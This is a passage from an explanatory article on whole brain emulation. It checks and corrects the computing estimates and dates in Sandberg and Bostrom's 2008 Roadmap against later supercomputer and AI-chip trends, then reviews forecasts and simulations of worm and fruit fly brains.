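| 6 | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1 million |
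| 10 | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

At level 4, the number of synapses determines the computing power needed, because there are about ten thousand of them for every neuron. At level 5, dendrites branch so often that most compartments have to be ten micrometres long or less, which makes compartments roughly as numerous as synapses. Voltages can change within a fraction of a millisecond, so the model needs 10,000 updates a second. At more detailed levels, the number of compartments is multiplied by the number of chemicals in each.

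Simulating the body and its surroundings adds little to these totals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a full set of muscles would take about 10^14 FLOPS and lifelike vision at most 10^15, a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

Earlier estimates for the whole brain ranged from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do similar visual work and scaled up the result, which gave about 10^14. Merkle worked out how many nerve signals the brain's energy supply could support, and got 2 × 10^15. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second, which makes 2 × 10^16. The physicist Jack Tuszynski reached 10^28 by treating the protein units of microtubules as switches. Better measurements of synapses would not make these estimates agree, because they are based on counts of different things, and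 the choice of level of detail affects the result far more than any measurement does.

### From speed to dates

Sandberg and Bostrom worked from a starting point and a rate of growth to estimate the year in which computers would reach a given speed. They expressed growth as a decade time, the number of years a technology takes to improve tenfold, and used two trends.

The cautious trend came from the prices of ordinary computers. In 2007 a dollar bought about 2.3 million FLOPS, and the amount grew tenfold every 6.4 years. A million dollars therefore bought 2.3 × 10^12 FLOPS. Level 4 needs 10^18 FLOPS, which would take 5.6 tenfold increases, or about 36 years, giving a date of 2042.

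The optimistic trend came from supercomputers. Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10^15 FLOPS in 2008, and speeds on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^18 FLOPS takes three tenfold steps, or 11.1 years, which gives 2019. Level 5 takes seven steps, or 25.9 years, which gives 2033.

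| Level | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computers | Enough memory for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2068 | 2019 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2087 | 2029 |
| 10 | 2111 | 2201 | 2069 |

All these dates are supposed to be for a project spending $1 million on its computer. For a "Manhattan project" spending $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract the time computing power takes to grow a thousandfold, which is 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend and 19.1 on the other. They make a similar subtraction for animals with fewer synapses. A mouse has about a thousandth of the human number, so a mouse emulation at the same level could come 11 to 19 years sooner, and a macaque emulation three to five years sooner.

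The Roadmap concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century". The supercomputer trend easily supports this. On the trend for ordinary computers, $1 million would not buy enough speed until 2068, and $1 billion would buy it in 2049, just before mid-century.

### Checking the arithmetic

The three factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Correcting the error adds a factor of ten, or four to six years. That is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the method, because the calculation counts a thousand updates a second for every synapse, and a synapse does very little until a spike reaches it. In simpler models, a program can update a synapse only when a spike arrives, working out in one step what has changed in the meantime. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a rate Sandberg and Bostrom use in discussing simulators, 10^15 synapses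 receive 10^15 spikes a second. At ten operations each, that comes to 10^16 FLOPS, a thousandth of 10^19. Direct electrical connections between cells would raise the requirement again, but a range of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPS seems to describe level 4 better than any single number.

The level 5 estimate, by contrast, is ten times too high. Its thousand operations per compartment come from the comparison of neuron models that favoured Izhikevich's. In that comparison, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond. That count already includes every update within the millisecond, so the multiplier should be 1,000 milliseconds per second, not 10,000 updates per second, and the total should be 10^21.

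The same figure is wrong again in the appendix of earlier estimates, where the last entry is Sandberg and Bostrom's own. They multiply 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments and by 1,200 to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, treating operations per millisecond as operations per second. The correct result is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPS, which agrees with the corrected level 5 figure. The entry also gives the memory as 10^28 bits, when it should be about 10^17.

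The roadmap also lists real simulations, which allow a rough check on its calculated demands. In 2006 a group simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each, with 11 billion synapses, on a machine rated at 11.5 trillion FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the machine's speed by the number of synapses to get 1,045 FLOPS per synapse. But the program took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time would have needed about 6 million FLOPS per synapse, or 6 × 10^21 FLOPS for 10^15 synapses. A simpler spiking model of 8 million neurons ran ten times slower than real time on about 11 trillion FLOPS, and scaling it up in the same way gives roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOPS. Both figures are close to the calculated demands, though they rest on the generous assumption that a program could grow enormously without losing efficiency.

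The optimistic dates have a more serious fault. They are supposed to be for $1 million, but they almost certainly start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. Starting from its 1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 and assuming a tenfold increase every 3.7 years reproduces every date in that column once each is rounded down. Elsewhere Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for supercomputer prices, by which $1 million bought only 10^13 FLOPS in 2008. Starting from there adds 7.4 years, which moves level 4 to 2026 and level 5 to 2041. The subtraction for a billion-dollar project is wrong for the same reason. A billion dollars is only ten times the price of Roadrunner, so it saves 3.7 years, and a billion-dollar project could not reach level 5 until 2030, instead of 2022.

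The dates below include both kinds of correction. In each pair, the earlier year follows the supercomputer trend and the later year follows the trend for ordinary computers.

| | As printed | Corrected price only | Corrected price and speed | The same, for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 2019 or 2042 | 2026 or 2042 | 2030 or 2049 | 2019 or 2030 |
| Level 5 | 2033 or 2068 | 2041 or 2068 | 2037 or 2061 | 2026 or 2042 |

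The mistakes at level 5 partly cancel, and "before mid-century" survives on the same terms as before.

Sandberg and Bostrom excused the roughness of their estimates by pointing out that a tenfold error in complexity adds only about five years. That is true, but an error in the growth rate can shift the dates far more. For ordinary computers, they gave a 95% range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the decade time, the time a tenfold increase takes. Putting the two ends of that range into their formula moves the date for level 5, as printed, to 2045 or 2102.

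The supercomputer rate is also doubtful as a measure of price. It came from the Top500, which records speeds but not prices. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that speeds were growing so fast partly because builders were putting more processors into each machine, which makes a machine faster but no better value. When they plotted supercomputer-style performance against price, performance per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy a corrected level 5 in 2069, and $1 billion would in 2046.

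### What computers have done since

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first machine on the Top500 to reach 10^18 FLOPS (exascale). It scored 1.102 × 10^18 on the ranking's standard test in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). According to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022), many accounts credited China with two exascale machines by then, one of them more than a year old, but neither was entered for the ranking. Exascale therefore arrived only two or three years after the roadmap's date of 2019.

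The top speed has since fallen much further behind the projection. If speeds had kept growing tenfold every 3.7 years, the fastest computer in late 2026 would reach about 10^20 FLOPS. TOP500 (2026) lists the fastest computer, LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS, about a forty-fifth of the projection and only twice Frontier's speed. Since Roadrunner, the top speed has grown tenfold about every 5.5 years.

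The gap between projected and actual speed is wider lower down the ranking. Sandberg and Bostrom also projected the speed of the computer in 500th place, reasoning that a serious research project could get access to one. Their formula gives about half an exaflop for late 2026. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the actual speed is 2.857 petaflops (2.857 × 10^15), at least 150 times less. All 500 machines together reach 19.57 exaflops, a fifth of what the trend projected for the fastest machine alone.

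Part of the explanation is that spending has moved elsewhere. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 ranking, the fewest ever, and its organisers say that growth has moved to clusters built for AI. Those clusters now hold most of the relevant hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 "bit-operations" a second, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each value. For arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, that is about 9 × 10^16 FLOPS for $1 million. The roadmap's price formula for supercomputers predicted about 7 × 10^17 for that date, and its formula for ordinary computers predicted 2 × 10^15. The actual figure is between the two, and proportionally a little nearer to the higher one.

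Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is a decade time of 5.8 years. If that continued, these would be the costs and dates:

| Speed needed | Cost of the chips at the end of 2025 | When $1 million would be enough | When $1 billion would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (level 4, corrected) | About $110 million | 2037 | Already |
| 10^21 (level 5, corrected) | About $11 billion | 2049 | 2032 |
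| 10^22 (level 5, as printed) | About $110 billion | 2055 | 2037 |

A few companies could already pay for level 5 by this estimate. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the site could in principle reach 1.5 × 10^21. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide equal more than 15 million H100s. Those chips could run about fifteen human brains at the corrected level 5 demand, or one or two at the printed one.

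These comparisons make the hardware look better than it is, however. The prices cover only the chips, not the buildings, networks or electricity, and the speeds are peaks that real programs seldom approach. The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while the figures above are for 16-bit ones. Because the brain is noisy, the stored values don't need great precision, and the roadmap gives each variable a single byte. But a simulation adds up ten thousand tiny changes a second, and rounding can erase changes that are too small. If the calculation needed 64 bits, the same chips would run at most a quarter as fast. Sandberg and Bostrom had foreseen something like this. They hoped that emulation could use cheap chips designed for computer games, but worried that the mass market might move towards chips less suited to emulation.

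The Roadmap identifies heat as the limit likely to be reached first. It cites a 2004 study that put the practical ceiling for massively parallel machines of familiar design between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS, because of the difficulty of removing heat. The printed demand for level 5 is above that range, so the date of 2033 implicitly depends on a successor to present-day electronics. The corrected demand is at the top of the range. The Frontier supercomputer performs 52 billion operations a second for each watt it uses. At that efficiency, level 4 at 10^19 FLOPS would take about 190 megawatts, and level 5 at 10^21 would take 19 gigawatts, the output of perhaps twenty large power stations. AI chips working at low precision are considerably more efficient, but emulating a single person would still take a very large amount of electricity for some time.

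### Moving the data

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem. In their data, the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while the speed of reading it took 18.9 years to improve as much, so a computer would take longer and longer to read everything it stored. They suggested spreading an emulation over many small processors, each with its own memory. But although they list communication between processors among the capabilities emulation requires, their dates do not take it into account.

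Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine also leads on a second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, which reads from memory much more irregularly. On that test it reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its headline speed. A brain simulation has to deliver each spike to thousands of synapses scattered through memory, so it probably has more in common with the second test.

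Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press article, estimates that the simplest useful model of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) and the human equivalent about 20,000. The human version would take one to three million gigabytes of memory, somewhat less than the roadmap's eight million for level 4, and about 10^19 FLOPS, which equals the corrected figure. The agreement on speed may be partly luck, because Schons also estimates that a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations a second to simulate, which comes to only 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons. The higher figure may be the combined speed of the 20,000 GPUs, which the model needs for their memory.

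Even then, Schons expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. None of the dates in the roadmap are adjusted for this, and it would be hard to say how far they should shift.

A project without enough computing power could also run its emulation slowly. A model running at a hundredth of normal speed needs a hundredth of the FLOPS, though the same amount of memory. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, the lower FLOPS requirement brings the date forward by 7.4 years. Emulating ten minutes of brain activity would take almost seventeen hours, too slow for a conversation at a normal pace. But the emulation would show whether the method works, which most neuroscientists would want to know first.

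### Simulations as large as a brain

According to Asimov Press, the closest model of a whole human brain so far is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai. It ran 86 billion model neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of real speed. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, which must have taken about ten hours, and the GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

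Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The whole model therefore had about 5 × 10^13, a twentieth of the number in the roadmap's calculation. More importantly, nobody had mapped any of them. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which shows the large bundles of fibres between regions but no individual cells. The network has the right number of neurons and a plausible large-scale layout, but it is not a copy of that person's brain. It also does not meet the minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation.

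Neuron counts have never been a good measure of progress toward emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, which by their estimate matches a human brain. It ran on 27 processors and took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. The program saved a great deal of memory by generating connections at random each time it needed them instead of storing them. An emulation could not do this, because it would have to store a real person's connections. The Fudan model has fewer synapses but ran about 35,000 times faster.

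Other groups have built large models of single regions. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) covers the preliminary step of setting up a large network on many chips. It cites a human-scale model of the cerebellum that ran on Japan's K computer, and models of the human cerebral cortex and part of the hippocampus. For the mouse, the Allen Institute mentions a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, though Asimov Press gives the number as 50,000. Both figures are less than 1% of the mouse's neurons.

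Most of these models set their connections statistically, using the average number of synapses between one type of cell and another. Sandberg and Bostrom described a similar practice in 2008, when modellers typically drew the differences between neurons from a random distribution. They added that a model built from a scan should need no more storage than a random one of the same design, as long as the random one stores its randomly drawn values. Today's simulations are therefore a fair test of the hardware an emulation would need, but they cannot test whether an emulation would behave like the brain it came from.

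### Whether emulation would come gradually or suddenly

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the consequences of emulation to depend partly on which of the three capabilities, scanning, interpretation or simulation, matured last.

If computing power were the last requirement to be met, researchers would already know how to scan a brain and turn the images into a model, and would emulate larger animals as faster computers became available. Emulations of a mouse, a cat and a monkey would appear in turn, at intervals fairly predictable from the price of computers. On the roadmap's figures, a macaque emulation would come only three to five years before a human one, but a mouse emulation would come at least a decade before, which would give society time to prepare.

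If the last obstacle were a piece of knowledge, such as how to tell from an image what a synapse does, computers and microscopes would keep improving until somebody solved the problem. A small team with modest machines could then go from emulating simple animals to emulating people very quickly, and society might have little time to consider the prospect.

If the work were limited by scanning throughput or computing power, its pace would depend on money. Governments or companies could speed it up by buying more machines, and would have more control over whether it happened at all. Sandberg and Bostrom note that money is much less effective when researchers lack basic knowledge. Funding that arrived after they had solved the basic problems would mostly go into scaling up small demonstrations that already worked.

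In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was most likely to be held back by the computing power needed to run it in real time and the funding for large scanning facilities. That suggests emulation would arrive gradually, and that more money could bring it sooner. Computing power now looks unlikely to be the last requirement met, at least for level 4, because the shortage of biological data is a harder problem. By the roadmap's reasoning, this makes the sudden scenario more likely than it seemed at the time.

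But the sudden scenario also needs cheap scanning, and scanning a human brain is still enormously expensive. If a small team discovered tomorrow how to read function from images, it could not secretly emulate a person, because it would first need thousands of microscope-years or a very large budget. It might move quickly from a fly to a mouse, but until scanning became several hundred times cheaper, going from a mouse to a human would take an industrial project that outsiders could hardly miss. The warning time therefore depends on whether scanning costs fall before or after somebody solves the problem of interpretation, and nobody has a good way to forecast when that problem will be solved.

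### Later forecasts

The dates in the roadmap are lower limits, but readers can easily mistake them for predictions. The sentence about mid-century, which begins with a condition about level 5 and does not mention scanning, makes this mistake more likely.

Sandberg returned to the question in 2013, in a paper on the feasibility of whole brain emulation, and in 2014, with a Monte Carlo model of its development. The model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. This suits the problem much better than a table of single years, although the spread can be no better than the input ranges its author chooses. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Sandberg called emulation "a very ambitious and remote research goal", but one so well defined that people could analyse its feasibility "and possibly even timescales".

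Schons has since given dates and budgets in Asimov Press:

| Target | Date | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
| First convincing mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| First human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

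Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they apply only if the small-brain project succeeds. The error bars are very wide and extend only toward later dates, so the human date ranges from the late 2040s to about 2100. The Allen Institute repeats the estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". This is not an independent forecast, because Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, worked on the 2025 report with Zanichelli and Schons.

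Funded plans give the mouse date some support. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. A diagram in 2033 would leave some years of the decade to turn it into a working model. Recording brain activity is the larger problem, and Schons describes the alternative of inferring it from structure and chemistry as speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

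The budget for a human is harder to accept because it is lower than the $100 billion that Schons expects the first human wiring diagram to cost, and an emulation presumably needs such a diagram. The budget would be enough only if scanning becomes several times cheaper by the 2040s. That may well happen, since the $100 billion assumes present-day prices for microscopes and storage.

Computing is a very small part of these budgets. If chips kept improving at the rate Epoch AI measures, the 10^21 FLOPS of a corrected level 5 would cost about $1 million by 2049, in a project costing tens of billions. Sandberg and Bostrom's lower limit and Schons's forecast both fall around mid-century, but the roadmap's date depends on when computers become powerful enough, while Schons expects them to be ready before the biological data is.

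Faster progress in AI could shorten the wait, but Schons doubts it would do so by much. Emulation depends on dozens of steps, each of which can fail and hold up the next, and many involve physical tissue. A fixative takes time to soak in, and a microscope takes time to collect an image, no matter how good the software that analyzes it is. This argument is good for preparing and scanning tissue but weaker for proofreading, which Schons expects software to take over within a few years. An AI system that could work out from existing recordings how structure determines function would also remove the obstacle Schons thinks most important.

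The field is small enough for funding to change the dates considerably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and that including everyone in overlapping areas would probably not bring the total above 5,000. A few hundred million dollars might bring emulation of a fly or zebrafish brain forward by years.

Schons's forecasts are for generic brains, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom meant levels 4 and 5 to describe the synapses of one individual. The speed and memory they calculated would be about the same for either kind of model. Schons gives no date for emulating a specific person, and calls the transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder".

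## Emulating small animals first

Sandberg and Bostrom planned to work up to people through simpler animals, in two phases. In the first, researchers would develop their methods on small pieces of tissue and find out how much detail an emulation needs. The second would begin once they had an automated pipeline that could scan a sample, interpret the images and run the resulting model with little human help. After that, the main problem would be scale. Sandberg and Bostrom set these milestones:

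| Milestone | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Ground truth models | Systems whose workings biologists already know, for checking scans and models |
| Appropriate level | Finding whether brains have a usable scale separation, and where |
| Full cell simulation | A complete model of one cell (useful but not essential) |
| Body simulation | A virtual body, ideally good enough to fool a real animal connected to it |
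| Organism simulation | A typical member of a species, with nerves, body and surroundings, but no particular individual |
| Function deduction | Working out every relevant property from a scan |
| Complete inventory | A database of a nervous system's wiring and of the electrical behaviour of its cells and synapses |
| Automated pipeline | A working model from a tissue sample, without much human help |
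| Partial emulation | A retina, a ganglion or a circuit of visual cortex, from one animal's scan |
| Worm | An animal in which every adult has the same fixed set of neurons |
| Snail or insect | An animal that learns, with a check on whether its training survives |
| Mouse or rat | Proof that the method works on a mammal's brain |
| Larger mammal | Evidence on individuality, memory, skills and safety |
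| Human | An emulation that can interact with people |

The milestones do not have to come in this order, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the first emulated animal might not be a worm. The two phases also overlap more than the plan suggests, because the only convincing way to test the level of detail chosen in the first phase is to emulate a whole small animal, which is part of the second.

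### Checking the results

Sandberg and Bostrom compared neuroscience in 2008 to an early stage of software development, when programmers fixed bugs as they noticed them. Neuroscientists mostly checked results by repeating experiments or looking into anything odd. A project with many steps needs more systematic checks, because a tracing error could enter the model unnoticed and look like a fault in the biology.

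The roadmap's proposals included a "gold standard", a model of a small system at the highest possible resolution. Researchers would simplify it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably, to learn which details they could leave out. This is a sensible way to compare models with each other, but if the detailed model is wrong, a simplified version that agrees with it will be wrong too.

They also suggested artificial datasets with known answers. The program NETMORPH simulates the growth of nerve fibres and records every connection in the resulting network. Researchers can cut this network into virtual slices, run their reconstruction software on them, and count how many connections it gets right. This would test the tracing thoroughly if the virtual slices had the same kinds of damage and noise as real ones, but it would not show whether anyone can tell from an image how a synapse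 behaves.

The most demanding check is to train an animal, scan it, and see whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who has reviewed worm simulations on his blog and on the forum LessWrong, described a good version of this experiment in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). He would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scan them and see whether each simulated worm responds as the living one did. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn something new.

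A generic model of the species cannot pass this test, since it would give every worm the same response. Modellers who do not know which worm had which training have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly. According to a commenter on a 2021 LessWrong post about worm emulation, the cryonics organisation Alcor ran a study in which worms learned to react to the smell of a chemical and still did so after researchers had vitrified and revived them. That shows the memory survives preservation, but nobody has yet read such a memory from a scan.

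### "No obstacles" in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom ended their report by saying they saw no "obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". They thought mapping a small brain in detail was entirely feasible and would be a critical first step. By their estimates, computers could already simulate the 950,000 neurons of a honeybee, or the 20,000 of the sea slug *Aplysia*, at a fairly coarse level.

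The roadmap was right about computing. It was also right in principle about mapping, but the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain took another sixteen years. The remaining obstacle was a lack of data on what the neurons do, which Sandberg and Bostrom note elsewhere in the report. They say that the worm *C. elegans* still lacked detailed electrical measurements, probably because its neurons are so small, and they suggest freshwater snails and fruit flies as alternatives. The word "attempting" is therefore important, because it was already possible to attempt a worm emulation in 2008, and several groups had done so.

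### The worm

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. They had traced its neurons by hand over 15 years, using coloured pens on printed micrographs, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The result combined parts of five animals.

Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, looked for simulations that used the map of the nematode *C. elegans*'s neural connections. A project at the University of Oregon planned a full model in the late 1990s, with a body and a complete set of senses, but apparently never published one. Another group released an initial report in 1998 but, as far as he could find, published nothing more. Around 2004, a team at Hiroshima University produced a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The team didn't know the strengths of the worm's connections, so it used a machine-learning algorithm to find values that worked, which Kaufman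 called "kind of cheating".

Two new projects were under way when he wrote. OpenWorm, a volunteer collaboration that Stephen Larson coordinated, was assembling what biologists already knew into an open-source model. At MIT, David Dalrymple was starting a project called Nemaload because he thought existing knowledge was not enough. He compared the wiring diagram to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed. He wanted to stimulate individual neurons with light thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded.

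Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. According to the 2021 LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, when another user pressed him, he put the probability of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012. Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be.

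Kaufman was more cautious, and guessed that a worm simulation would take about ten more years, for a total of 25 years of work. He supposed that a human emulation would need a hundred times as much discovery, or 2,500 years, and that this could fall to 250 if early successes attracted more people and sped up the work tenfold. He calls this calculation very rough, and the factor of a hundred is a guess. Years of work are also a poor measure of difficulty here, because hardly anyone was doing the work.

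That last point became the main dispute over the 2021 post. One commenter compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket on its tail, which SpaceX achieved in 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, the commenter argued, nobody should have concluded that it would take centuries. Dalrymple said that $1 million in early funding would have kept his project alive, and in the comments he explained why the subject had attracted so little academic effort. Another commenter objected that the post confused simulating a typical worm with uploading a particular worm, which is much harder because it requires reading that worm's synapses.

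Lack of funding is only part of the explanation. In 2023 Randi and colleagues did much of what Dalrymple had proposed, and found that the wiring predicted the worm's responses very poorly. More money in 2012 would probably have produced this discouraging result sooner, but not a working worm by 2014. The earlier result would still have been useful, because researchers would have known what to measure next.

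Researchers also disagreed early on about whether the worm was the right animal. Kenneth Hayworth told Kaufman that scientists did not even know whether many of its synapses excite or inhibit, and that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier. Larson replied that nobody had a wiring diagram of the retina, that biologists still argued about its cell types, and that a simulation helps by showing exactly which facts are missing. Both were partly right. Not knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit was a serious gap, but emulation of the retina has not overtaken emulation of the worm.

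### What the worm models do now

OpenWorm can make a virtual body crawl. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so its modellers inferred many of the rest from other species. Signals in the model run from the neurons to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense its own movements.

BAAIWorm, a model that Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, closes this loop. It has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 kinds of ion channel. These drive a soft body with 96 muscles, and the worm's movements change what it senses. It moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The modellers compared five of the neurons with direct electrical recordings and grouped the others with them by function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's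 activity resembled recordings from real worms. Removing the fibres or the synapses disrupted both this activity and the worm's forward movement. But the synapse strengths were still fitted, as in the Hiroshima work, rather than measured in an animal.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks, without modelling the biology, on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds. Extending them to the full 180 time steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms if accuracy kept improving with data at the same rate. Under the roadmap's definitions, even a successful model of this kind would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

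None of these models learns, and none includes neuropeptides, although biologists have matched 461 pairs of worm peptides and receptors. Combining data from many animals may also blur the differences that a model of a particular worm would need to capture, since as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still described simulating the worm as an open problem, and attributed OpenWorm's slow progress over a decade to a shortage of data. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the test bed for a model that starts from molecules, wiring and activity together. If the aim is to discover which details matter, the worm is probably still the best choice, because it is the only animal in which researchers can measure nearly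 everything.

### A fly brain with one free parameter

Fruit fly models have overtaken worm models in one respect, because they take their wiring from a scan and researchers have tested their predictions on living flies.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each is a single point that obeys the same two equations:

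dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. g then fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ), and v follows it more slowly, over 20 milliseconds (T). If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 themselves. They took the other values from earlier work, and the sign of each connection from the transmitter predictions of Eckstein and colleagues.

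Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

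For a broader test, they used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of living flies, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the 95% accuracy that Futurism reported. But only 14 of the types extended the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14 with only one false positive.

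Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% without the 106 from the screen. Some of the predictions were new. The model predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to attraction. In living flies, activating these neurons suppressed the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, one group of touch neurons has 78 synapses onto a key grooming neuron. The model predicted that this group would still not activate the grooming neuron strongly, and imaging confirmed this.

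Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so switching on an inhibitory neuron often does nothing because there is no activity to suppress. This is probably why the model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong, and when the researchers blocked the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea, flies behaved as if the neuron had been switched off. The model has no neuropeptides, gap junctions, hunger or learning. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever these matter, and they cite the worm atlas as a warning.

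### Training the unknowns

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead set the missing properties by training a model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from earlier maps of small regions and repeated it across the eye. Training set 734 quantities that the maps did not contain, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is between two given types.

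They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted which of 32 cell types respond to light getting brighter and which to light getting dimmer, and they identified the fly's known motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5. Models with the wiring intact but random values for the unknown quantities still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but they predicted the motion preferences poorly. Models trained on the task with only a coarse version of the wiring also did badly.

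So wiring plus a known function can make up for a good deal of missing data. But the method requires knowing what the circuit is for, which is feasible for motion detection and much harder for most of a mammal's brain. The 50 models also reached similar performance with different values, so a model can do the fly's job without working exactly as the fly does. This matters for an emulation, which has to reproduce the causes of behaviour.

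### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Philip Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that follows a taste trail, stops to clean its antennae as virtual dust builds up, then walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Futurism quoted the company as describing behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit" dynamics.

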